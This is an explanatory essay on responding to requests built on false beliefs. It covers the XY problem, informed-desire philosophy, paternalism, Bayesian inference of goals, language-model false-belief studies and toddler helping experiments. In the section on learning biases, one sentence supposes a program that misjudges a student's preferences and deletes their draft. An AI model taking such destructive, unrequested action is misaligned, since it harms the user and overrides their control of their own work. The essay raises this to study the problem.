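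Some aims depend on the false belief, so the hearer can't assume that an informed speaker would still have them. If a traveller is going to the coast for a concert that the organisers have cancelled, a clerk who knows this should not work out which train would get there in time, because the traveller would probably not want a ticket if they knew.

The test can also have several right answers. Someone asks an office manager to book the second-floor meeting room for ten people, not knowing that decorators are working in it. The rooms on the first and third floors are the same size and free. If the person cares only about having a room that size, the manager can book either one, but has to tell the person which, so that the group doesn't go to the second floor.

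The test helps in a common case that programmers call the "XY problem". Someone wants to achieve X, wrongly thinks that Y is the way to do it, and asks only about Y. In the usual example, a person asks how to get the last three characters of a file name. The person wants the file's extension, the part after the dot, and assumes that extensions always have three letters. A correct answer to the question would produce "ocx" for "report.docx". If the person knew that extensions vary in length, they would ask how to get everything after the last dot.

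An XY problem, in which someone asks how to do Y in the mistaken belief that it will achieve X, is harder to notice than a request for a withdrawn train, because Y is possible. The hearer has to guess the plan behind the request, as with the traveller who takes the 10:05 to catch the noon ferry. Someone who asks how to get the last three characters of a filename may need the file extension, but some people really do want the last three characters. A helper who refuses to answer until they explain themselves is treating a sound question as a mistake. It would often be better to answer the question and mention extensions as well.

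### Theories of informed desire

Moral philosophers have used the same idea to explain what makes something good for a person. Getting what we want does not always benefit us. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Many philosophers have therefore based a person's good on what the person would want if better informed.

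In the nineteenth century, Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* gave a demanding version, in which a person's future good on the whole is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of every course open to them. Richard Brandt's 1979 version counts a desire as rational if it would survive vivid exposure to the relevant facts and logic, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.

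In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines two versions of one person. A is the actual person, and A+ is what A would become with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and with no faults in his reasoning about means and ends. We ask A+ what he would want himself to seek if he were in A's position, rather than what he wants for himself, which might be useless to A. For example, A+ already has all the information and wants no more, but he may well think that A should look for some.

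Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels ill and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids instead, even knowing how much Lonnie would dislike them.

Railton asks what is good for Lonnie, but a waiter taking Lonnie's order only needs to know what he would order if he knew he was dehydrated. The answers may differ, because people knowingly ask for things that are bad for them. For example, a smoker who understands the risks and asks for cigarettes has made an informed request.

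Philosophers still disagree about whether informed desires can explain what is good for someone. David Enoch asks why a theory that starts from people's desires should prefer informed desires to the ones people actually have. As Sobel reports the argument, putting a new battery in a watch makes sense only because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. Sobel answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing, much as ice cream tasters clean their palates to find out which flavour they really prefer.

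A clerk can mostly ignore this dispute. The request for the 9:15 is like the watch, because the traveller wants to arrive before lunch whether or not asking for that train is a good way to do so. The clerk therefore has an ordinary reason to correct the belief behind the request. Enoch's challenge becomes serious only if the clerk uses information to revise what the traveller ultimately wants.

### How much the imagined speaker should know

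Connie Rosati objects, in a 1995 paper reviewed by Norlin (1995), that an adviser with full information may be too unlike the person who needs the advice. To understand how it hurts people to hear a friend freely point out their failings, the adviser has to empathize with them. But a person who lacks empathy has little reason to care what an empathetic adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like it.

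Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of deliberate obtuseness is choosing what sort of person to become, and appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that no settled personality would be left to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine.

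Sobel published a related objection in 1994, and *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lays out its steps. Suppose an adviser can judge a life properly only by living it. An adviser who lives many lives in turn and remembers them will start each new life with knowledge the real person would not have. An adviser who forgets each life before starting the next will make separate judgements, which may contradict each other. The post answers that the objection demands an adviser who never makes mistakes, a standard no way of making moral decisions could meet.

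A simpler reply is to give the imagined speaker less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to theories that require knowing everything about the options, and suggests that Rosati might accept one that required only what the person is capable of knowing. The LessWrong post quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Mark Murphy. Railton says that we have fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change if a few beliefs changed. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. People can also tell, without living through another life, whether they would want a seat on a train that doesn't run.

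Changing one belief is often not enough, though. A traveller who learned only that the 9:15 had gone would ask what else there was, rather than ask for the 8:50. To arrive at a new request, the clerk has to imagine a traveller who also knows the alternatives.

The new request may also rest on a mistake. A traveller trying to catch the noon ferry might say "Then put me on the 10:05" without knowing that this train reaches the port too late. The clerk has to repeat the test until the request no longer depends on anything false. This may take a few rounds, but the better-informed traveller is still recognisably the person at the counter.

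The right response is less clear when the traveller has no false belief but is unaware of some fact, such as a cheaper fare on Thursdays. Williams allows that people can have reasons they don't know about, but thinks the unknown fact has to bear fairly closely on what they are doing. Otherwise we say only that they would have a reason if they knew. The cheaper fare is worth mentioning to someone with a free week, but a clerk who booked Thursday because of it would be doing much more than correcting a mistake.

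### When the hearer is the one who is wrong

Unlike A+, a clerk doesn't know everything, so in practice step two replaces the speaker's belief with the hearer's, which may be mistaken. If the bottle does contain gin, the host who pours it down the sink has wasted it. As the figures for cancer questions showed, most of a checker's rejections can be wrong, and a program that acted on them would mostly change requests that had nothing wrong with them.

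This is a good reason to take Mill's condition of certainty seriously. The test still has some use, because a hearer who follows the literal words is also relying on a belief that the speaker is right. When the speaker and hearer disagree and neither has better evidence, the hearer can check the timetable again or ask the speaker.

The hearer may also be right about the facts but wrong about the speaker's aims. A ticket clerk makes this mistake by selling a seat on the 8:50, which requires a change of trains, to someone who can't manage one. Later researchers have used probability to weigh the goals a speaker might have, but even a good estimate will sometimes be wrong about a particular speaker.

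Replacing the speaker's aims with the hearer's own is worse. Williams takes an example from a Henry James story, in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and his family keep insisting even though they know that nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however carefully he thought it over. No correction of his beliefs would make him ask to enlist, so the informed-request test does not support them.

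The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. On the view it calls weak paternalism, we may restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. Strong paternalists would also interfere when the mistake is about values.

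### Repairing a request without saying so

A developer tells a colleague, "Correct the tax rate in the invoice file," but the program reads the rate from a settings file. The colleague corrects the settings file and replies "Done." The bills are now right, as the developer wanted, and nobody had to stop work to discuss it. The developer would very likely have agreed if asked first. Even young children sometimes override a request this way, handing an adult something that works instead of the useless thing the adult asked for.

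The developer still thinks the rate is in the invoice file, so when the tax changes next year, the developer will edit that file and the bills will be wrong. The colleague has also made a decision that was the developer's to make. The developer may know that another program reads the settings file and needs the old rate.

The colleague's edit to the settings file may have been paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone acts paternalistically if they interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy, without the person's consent, and only because they believe it will benefit the person or promote the person's interests or values. The colleague did not have consent, but whether the edit interfered with the developer's autonomy is harder to say. The encyclopedia counts it as interference to withhold information that a person has a right to have, and a developer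 can reasonably claim a right to know which file has changed.

Mill's bridge example gives only limited support to silent repair. The passer-by turns the man back but does not take him over a different bridge. A hearer can usually stop a speaker in the same way without force, by holding off on the request. Choosing a substitute goes further, and Mill's point that the man does not desire to fall into the river does not show where he would like to cross instead.

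The passer-by also acts only because there is no time to warn the man, whereas a clerk nearly always has time to mention the 9:15. Sometimes an assistant doesn't, as when the traveller is asleep and the last seat on the 8:50 is about to sell. Buying it may be sensible, especially if the ticket is refundable. But the shortage of time excuses only acting before explaining, and the assistant can still explain in the morning.

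Mill also favours telling people in his example of the sale of poisons. He would let the law require a warning label, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing is poisonous. But he objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because it would always add expense and would sometimes stop people from buying poison for legitimate uses. A note saying "The rate was in the settings file, so I changed it there" is like the label because it leaves the developer free to object.

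Joel Feinberg, who wrote about when the law may protect people from themselves, thought that a choice is less than fully voluntary if it rests on a mistake about a relevant fact, as Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. On Feinberg's view, a choice has to be more voluntary when the possible harm is more serious or harder to reverse. By that standard, a colleague should check a request to delete the customer database much more carefully than a request to book a room. Feinberg was mainly concerned with criminal law, but he also applied the idea to how individuals treat each other.

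His position, soft paternalism, allows others to step in when someone is not choosing fully voluntarily, to inform them or point out a fault in their reasoning. If the person then chooses voluntarily, others must respect the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to a version of the bridge example in which the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger, but must let him cross if he knows and still wants to. Likewise, a traveller who hears that the 9:15 has gone gets to choose what to do next, even if the clerk would have chosen differently.

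A mistaken request can still contain useful information about what the speaker wants. The traveller's request for the 9:15 shows roughly when the traveller wants to leave and that a direct train appeals, and the clerk should use both facts in suggesting another train. Feinberg described nonvoluntary choices as "the genuine choices of no one at all", which might suggest that a hearer can disregard such a request entirely. Arneson thinks this is an exaggeration, partly because some people have a settled impulsive character, so a hasty choice may be typical of them.

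Arneson also rejects the idea that a right against paternalism could be absolute, because interferences vary so much in size. A seat belt law restricts people far less than a theocracy that dictates how they live, and the benefit of interfering can be enormous. Silent repairs vary in the same way. If a developer asks for changes to "invoces.txt" and the only similar file is "invoices.txt", a colleague who opens the right file without comment barely interferes, and mentioning the typo might distract the developer more than it helps. Changing a settings file that other programs use is a bigger decision, and the colleague should at least mention it.

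## Inferring a mistaken speaker's goal

The informed-request test holds a speaker's other aims fixed, so a hearer who uses it has to know those aims. Few travellers tell a ticket clerk why they want the 9:15. The clerk has to infer the reason from the request, which also depends on the traveller's false belief.

### Working out the belief and the goal together

Bayes' rule shows how to infer both at once:

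P(g, b | r) ∝ P(r | g, b)·P(g)·P(b)

Here *r* is the request, *g* a possible goal and *b* a possible belief. P(g) and P(b) are the probabilities the hearer assigned to that goal and belief before the speaker said anything. P(r | g, b) is the probability that someone with that goal and belief would make this request. The hearer multiplies the three numbers for every combination of goal and belief, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. This version simplifies by treating goals and beliefs as independent before the request. A daily commuter, for example, is more likely than a tourist both to want an early arrival and to have heard about a timetable change.

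Suppose the clerk is sure that the traveller is using the old timetable. In the clerk's experience, 70% of travellers mainly want to arrive by noon, 20% want the lowest fare and 10% want a direct ride. On the old timetable, the 9:15 was one of two trains that suited people who had to arrive by noon, and one of two direct trains, so about half of the travellers in each of these groups would ask for it. The 9:15 was expensive, so only one in ten of those who wanted the lowest fare would ask for it.

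| Goal | Probability before the request | Chance of asking for the 9:15 | Product | Probability after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive by noon | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Lowest fare | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Direct ride | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The request makes it much less likely that the speaker wants the lowest fare. The other two goals make the request equally probable, so the speaker is still seven times as likely to want to arrive by noon as to want a direct ride.

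Suppose the clerk can offer three other trains. The 8:50 arrives before noon but requires a change, the 10:05 is direct but arrives at 12:20, and a slow afternoon train is the cheapest. Each train suits one of the traveller's possible goals, so the 8:50 has an 83% chance of being the right one, the 10:05 a 12% chance and the slow train a 5% chance. The clerk should suggest the 8:50, though it will be wrong for about one traveller in six.

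A large suitcase could change the answer. If half of the travellers with large suitcases mainly want a direct ride, 40% want to arrive by noon and 10% want the lowest fare, the same calculation gives 54% for a direct ride and 43% for arriving by noon. The clerk should then suggest the 10:05.

The clerk doesn't have to know in advance that the traveller has the old timetable. Suppose only 5% of travellers do, and that one in a thousand of the others asks for the 9:15 by a slip of the tongue. About 96% of requests for the 9:15 then come from travellers with the old timetable, and the probabilities of the three goals hardly change.

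A hearer who assumes that the speaker knows the facts can infer the wrong goal. Suppose someone uses a booking program to buy a ticket for the 10:05 train, which reaches the port at 12:20. If the program assumes that people know when their trains arrive, it will conclude that this person doesn't want the noon ferry and will have no reason to mention an earlier train.

### The closed noodle shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers a person's beliefs and preferences together. Most earlier methods assumed that people choose what is best for them, apart from random errors. Such a method can predict that someone will smoke every day without detecting that the person wants to quit.

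Their program works with simulated people who have preferences, beliefs about the world and possibly a weakness for temptation. A simulated person chooses an action *a* with a probability proportional to e^(α·EU(a)), where EU(a) is how good the action seems given that person's own beliefs. If α is zero, the choice is random, and the larger α is, the more reliably the person picks whatever seems best. To represent temptation, the model divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, so a reward counts for less the further away it is. "Naive" people do not foresee that they will be tempted, while "sophisticated" people do and plan around it. The program tries many combinations of these features and calculates how probable each one makes the observed behaviour, as in the clerk's case but with more unknowns.

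The examples take place on a small street map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to the other, closer branch. The program infers either that she prefers the cafe but was naive about temptation, or that she chose more or less at random. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut store and reaches the cafe.

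Now suppose the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed. She may have been heading there without knowing this, and settled for the cafe. Her route suggests that she likes noodles a great deal if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. The program therefore has to infer her preferences and her beliefs at the same time.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with people in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had previously gone to the cafe by choice. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without being told what the walker knew. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. One person wrote that the walker had found the noodle shop closed and settled for the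 cafe. The three kinds of explanation that people gave most often were also the three to which the program assigned the highest probability.

In the third experiment, a walker chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 people agreed. With a margin of seven percentage points, people may have been evenly divided, but even an equal split would differ from a count of the walker's choices, which would favour donuts. The experiments show that the program reasons much as people do, but not that either is right, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check against.

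### What behaviour cannot settle

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner. But a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later than they did could have behaved the same way. A program that attributes the student's late nights to short-sightedness might conclude that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

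Poor planning can produce odd behaviour too. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a simulated person who wants a blue gem and uses a key to get closer to it, without first collecting two more keys needed for the rest of the route. The person fails because they did not think far enough ahead. A program that allows for such planning mistakes can still work out that they wanted the gem.

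Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to infer what someone wants. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's errors and biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

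At the ticket counter, all of these travellers would ask for the 9:15:

| What the traveller wants | What the traveller believes | How the traveller chooses |
|---|---|---|
| To arrive by noon | The 9:15 runs | Picks a train that serves the goal |
| To see how a new clerk copes | The 9:15 no longer runs | Picks a request that serves the goal |
| To arrive after noon | The 9:15 runs | Picks a train that defeats the goal |
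| Nothing in particular | Anything | Always asks for the 9:15 |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two travellers, absurd as they are, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. A person who wants something and pursues it sensibly takes about as long to describe as one who wants the opposite and always gets things backwards, since the second description only adds two minus signs. A person who has no wants and simply behaves as observed is among the simplest to describe. They also argue that a realistic account of human wants and biases is more complicated than these, but they offer this as a conjecture.

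More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including what the traveller would say if the clerk asked. Even a direct answer helps only if the clerk assumes that people usually say what they think. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption a normative assumption, and say that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want.

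Shah and colleagues tried two assumptions of this kind. The first was that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out the traveller who gets everything backwards. The second was that the observer already knows what someone wants in some situations, and can learn from those how the person tends to go wrong. In tests on simulated people, learning their biases worked somewhat better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that did the learning was imprecise enough to cancel out the benefit.

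A clerk can safely assume that most travellers act sensibly, believe what they read in a timetable and answer questions honestly. What a traveller has seen, said or been told then helps the clerk tell a false belief from an unusual wish. A traveller who holds last year's timetable, or who says "it's the one I always get", is probably mistaken, but one who has just opened the railway's email about the 9:15 probably isn't. If reading the email cuts the chance that someone relies on the old timetable from 5% to 0.05%, the probability that a request for the 9:15 is based on that timetable falls from 96% to about 17%. The clerk should then consider that the traveller misspoke, or wants something that isn't on the list of goals.

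### Whether language models recognise a user's false belief

A language model that helps a mistaken user needs to represent what the user believes as well as what is true. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford tested 24 models on this with 13,000 questions in a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In the Stanford interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a user who says they believe that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe people use. The answer is 10%, but ChatGPT explains that the figure is a myth.

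According to the publisher's press release, republished by Scimex as *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, models released since GPT-4o were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that...", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. The newer models could also tell true claims from false ones about 91% of the time. They could therefore usually recognize a false claim and report that someone else believed it, but they often failed to acknowledge the belief when the user held it.

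This looks like the reverse of accommodation, but at-issueness may explain the difference. "I believe that we use 10% of our brains" states the claim outright, while "How can I use the other 90% of my brain?" presupposes it.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated one of the study's tasks with ten open-weight models. Each question had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the right answer was always yes. On average, the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when X was true. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate when X was false.

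The models' written reasoning suggested why. In about 43% of sampled replies, the model mainly checked whether X was true, which it hadn't been asked to do. When X was false, these replies were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check facts, and accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for "believe" and similar verbs. When they told the models to check facts, it fell to 37%. The models could mostly report the belief but were answering a different question. Telling models not to check facts isn't a general remedy, because it would hurt users who need a correction.

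### How models pass false-belief tests

Psychologists use a story to test whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has distinguished Sally's belief from the marble's real location. Many language models also pass this test, but the story is common in their training data.

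Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied the internals of two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 2 27B. They ran each model on pairs of similar stories, such as one in which a character sees an object move and one in which she doesn't. Much as Yuan and colleagues did, they swapped the output of one attention head at a time between the runs to see which heads changed the answer. One group of heads, in the middle layers, registered whether the character's belief still matched reality. A mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the object's old or new location.

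The first group of heads did the same job when no mind was involved. In one set of stories, somebody photographs an object before it moves, and the question is where the object is in the photograph. In another task, a Python program copies a list and then changes the original, and the copy keeps its old value. The heads that mattered for beliefs were largely the ones that mattered for photographs (a correlation of 0.76) and for code (0.90). Sahin and colleagues also used the signal for an outdated photograph to change an answer about a belief, and it worked slightly better than the signal from the belief stories.

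These models therefore seem to treat Sally's belief as one kind of out-of-date record. That might be enough to recognise that a traveller has last year's timetable. But the stories contained only one change and two possible locations, and the experiment did not rule out additional mechanisms that handle only beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that attention heads it calls "belief heads" form in another family of models, Pythia, as those models learn to handle beliefs. The two findings may be compatible, since heads that matter for beliefs could also have other functions.

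*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) similarly describes one part of the model's internal state as holding a value and another as selecting between belief and reality. It builds on earlier work suggesting that models look back at what a character did and could see.

Small changes to the stories can still make a model fail. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study that searched for difficult variants, in which characters come and go, talk to each other and move things. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on these stories.

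### Using the belief to help

Language models can correctly identify what a person believes but fail to use that belief to predict what the person will do. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a story in which Mary takes a can of crisps to a supermarket cashier. The crisps are mouldy. Models correctly answer that Mary doesn't know this, then often predict that she will report the mould instead of paying.

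*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured this on a large set of such stories. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what the character knew 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the model was mostly predicting what someone who knew the truth would do. When the researchers reminded it of the character's mental state, its score rose to 63.2%. The model is small, but the gap also appeared in the two other models they tested on these stories.

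After predicting what a person will do, a helper must still decide what to do itself. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tested models on tasks that depended on characters' beliefs, with and without a correct list of those beliefs. A 27-billion-parameter model completed 22 of 40 tasks without the list and 30 with it. Given the list, a 9-billion-parameter model was almost perfect at answering a fixed question about which source to choose, but it completed only one of the 40 tasks, compared with two without the list. Claude completed 38 tasks without the list and 37 with it.

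Another approach has the model keep a record of what each person has seen. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) uses rules, such as one that a person's beliefs change only when they observe something or receive a message. The system then works out what the person will do from those beliefs and the person's goal. This raised GPT-5.4's average score on five sets of test questions from about 73% to 96%. The stories in these tests contain enough evidence to work out who saw what, but an assistant may not know which timetable a traveller has read.

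Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested assistants' help directly, using 390 requests based on a user's false belief. In their main example, a Python program stops with an error because it cannot find a package, and the user asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling the package changes nothing. Switching environments solves the problem.

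The researchers compared a prompt that only asked the model to help with one that asked it to first work out the user's beliefs and background, then use them in its solution. The second prompt usually produced better solutions, with an average gain of 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Qwen was also the main judge, though its scores agreed well with human experts' scores. A more serious weakness is that every request in the test contained a mistake, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms.

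Ruan and colleagues also examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents. They judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect, counting missing details as well as false beliefs. The agents noticed the problem and changed what they did in 19.1% of those cases. In most of the others, they followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification.

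## Do toddlers help according to an adult's false belief?

Language models can often say what a mistaken person believes but still fail to use that belief when they help. Psychologists have looked for both abilities in children. Until about the age of four, most children who are asked where Sally will look for a marble that was moved while she was away point to where it really is. But two experiments published in 2009 and 2010 suggested that children of 17 or 18 months allow for an adult's false belief when they help. If that is right, children can help a mistaken person get what they actually want before they can say much about the mistake. Other researchers have since questioned both the explanation and the results.

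### The caterpillar and the two boxes

Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, tested children one at a time with an adult and an assistant:

1. The adult looks into two empty boxes and leaves the room. The assistant teaches the child to lock and unlock the boxes with a wooden pin.
2. The adult returns with a toy caterpillar, shows it off excitedly and puts it in one of the boxes.
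3. The assistant moves the caterpillar to the other box and locks both. For half of the children, the adult has gone out to fetch some keys, and the assistant invites the child to "play a trick". For the other half, the adult stays and watches the switch, but looks away whenever the assistant locks a box.
4. The adult goes to the box that first held the caterpillar, which is now empty, pulls at the lid and can't open it. The adult then sits down between the boxes, looking puzzled and disappointed.
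5. The child gets a chance to help.

The adult names no object, but pulling at the lid is much like asking the toddler to open that box. Opening it is literal compliance, and fetching the caterpillar from the other box is repair. Which response helps depends on whether the adult saw the switch. An adult who missed it probably wants the caterpillar, while one who saw it knows the box is empty and so must want it open for some other reason.

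| Age | Adult missed the switch: child chose the toy's box | Adult saw the switch: child chose the box the adult had pulled |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| 2½ years | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

At every age, the children's choices differed according to whether the adult had seen the switch. The result is least convincing for the youngest group, because 11 of the 25 still went to the caterpillar when the adult had watched the switch. They may simply have found the caterpillar hard to leave alone.

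Some children also corrected the adult. Seven of the 12 older children whose adult had missed the switch tried to say where the caterpillar was, compared with only one of the 12 whose adult had watched it.

Buttelmann and colleagues tested 219 infants in the two younger groups but based their main analysis on 100. Of the rest, 44 never helped, and 32 helped only when a parent came along. The researchers dropped another 43 because the infant was fussy, an adult made an error, or the infant tried to grab the caterpillar during the switch. Including the 32 barely changed the results. Nobody knows what the 44 would have done if they had helped, so the figures describe only infants who were willing to help.

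Buttelmann and colleagues also considered whether the children might have thought only that the adult didn't know where the caterpillar was. They argue that this would not be enough, because the children would then have no reason to connect the adult's pulling on the box with the caterpillar. The children have to think that the adult believes the caterpillar is in that box. On this account, toddlers infer the adult's belief and goal together, roughly as the ticket clerk did about the 9:15.

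### A request for a "sefo"

The caterpillar task has only one toy that the adult could want. Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra (2010), in *Seventeen-month-olds appeal to false beliefs to interpret others' referential communication*, used two toys and had the adult ask for one aloud.

The adult shows the child two unfamiliar objects, the spout of a watering can and a lemon squeezer, puts each in its own box and leaves the room. A stranger comes out from behind a curtain, swaps the objects, gestures to the child to keep quiet and hides again. The adult comes back, points to one of the closed boxes and says, "There's a sefo in here," then opens both boxes without looking inside and asks, "Can you get the sefo for me?"

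Suppose the adult had put the spout in the box and the stranger swapped it with the squeezer from the other box. The adult's words and gesture now pick out the squeezer, but the adult means the spout, just as the speaker in Donnellan's example means the book beside the table. The child should go to the other box. If the adult came back in time to see the swap, the child should go to the box the adult pointed to.

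| Experiment | Adult missed the swap: child chose the other box | Adult saw the swap: child chose the box the adult pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The adult asks for "the sefo" | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 2. The adult asks for "it" | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 3. The adult does not mention the past | 9 of 12 | Not tested |

Experiment 2 tested whether the children succeeded only because they were learning a new word, and they did as well without one. In both of these first two experiments, the adult began by asking, "Do you remember what I put in here?" A child could take those words literally and fetch the object the adult had put there, without considering what the adult believed. To remove this shortcut, the adult in experiment 3 asked "Do you know what's in here?" instead, and the children still mostly chose the other box. Across the three experiments, 28 of the 36 children whose adult had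 missed the swap did so.

### Helping without thinking about beliefs

A child could bring the caterpillar for a much simpler reason, which is that the adult obviously wants it. Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues point out in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind* (2018) that the two versions of the caterpillar task differ in more than what the adult knows. When the adult leaves, the assistant moves the toy in secret, which suggests that it belongs to the adult, who was just enjoying it and presumably wants to go on playing. The whispering may also remind the child of hide-and-seek, where somebody comes back and looks for what is hidden. When the adult stays, there is no secret, and the adult watches someone else handle the toy without objecting, so the child might reasonably conclude that the adult has lost interest.

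Priewasser and colleagues call their alternative account "teleology". A child who reasons this way looks for facts that make an action worthwhile and doesn't consider how things seem to anyone else. In their example, it starts to rain at a birthday party. The cake would be better off under a shelter and the child knows where there is one, so the child has a reason to take the cake there. In the caterpillar task, it would be good for the adult to have the toy caterpillar, which is in the second box, but the adult is at the first. The child therefore fetches it. The child doesn't need to think about the adult's belief that the caterpillar is in the first box.

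Two details of the original study fit this reading. Some of the 2½-year-olds told the adult where the toy was before the adult had pulled at either lid, so, as Allen (2015) observes in *How to help*, they can't have worked out from the pulling that the adult wanted the toy. Allen also finds it odd that the 16-month-olds seemed to understand a false belief better than a true one. According to most theories, children learn about true beliefs first, but the pattern is unsurprising if the caterpillar drew them.

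### A third box

Priewasser and colleagues first repeated the caterpillar task with 28 children aged 20 to 32 months, following advice from Buttelmann, who checked videos of their procedure. They then tried to distinguish between the two readings by adding a third box that never held the toy. In the new conditions, the adult returned and pulled at this box.

If children rely on the adult's belief, they should help with the third box when the adult tries it, because an adult who thinks the caterpillar is in the first box can't be trying to get it out of the third. If children simply assume that the adult wants the caterpillar back, they should fetch it whichever wrong box the adult tries.

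| Boxes | Did the adult see the switch? | Toy's box | Box the adult pulled | Remaining box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No | 13 | 1 | |
| Two | Yes | 8 | 6 | |
| Three | No | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Three | Yes | 8 | 12 | 7 |

With two boxes, nearly all the children whose adult had missed the switch fetched the toy, as in the original study. In that study, most children whose adult had seen the switch opened the empty box, but here more than half of them fetched the toy. The researchers thought many of these children didn't know what the adult wanted.

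The difference between the two-box conditions also depends on how the researchers counted two children. Both gleefully opened the empty box to show the adult that the caterpillar had gone, then went straight to the box that held it. The table lists them as choosing the toy's box. Counting the first box each child touched, as the original study did, gives 11 of 14 and leaves no clear difference between the conditions.

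The three-box results favour the simpler reading. When the adult had missed the switch, 18 of 26 children fetched the caterpillar, compared with 8 of 27 when the adult had watched. This gap appeared even though the adult who had missed the switch was pulling at a box they had no reason to connect with the caterpillar, so their false belief could not explain which box they tried.

Priewasser and colleagues also calculated that their data count very strongly against the belief account, but the direct comparison of 18 in 26 with 8 in 27 is better evidence. The calculation assumes that if children used beliefs, about 81% would open the box the adult was pulling, as in the original study when the adult had watched the switch. Only 43% did so in Priewasser and colleagues' own two-box version of that condition, so the prediction was too high for their children, whatever explains their behaviour.

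Other objections are that the third box made the task harder to follow and that more than half of the children in the three-box study went to whichever box was in the middle. Also, the two conditions did not clearly differ when the adult pulled at the first box, as in the original task, but with the third box present.

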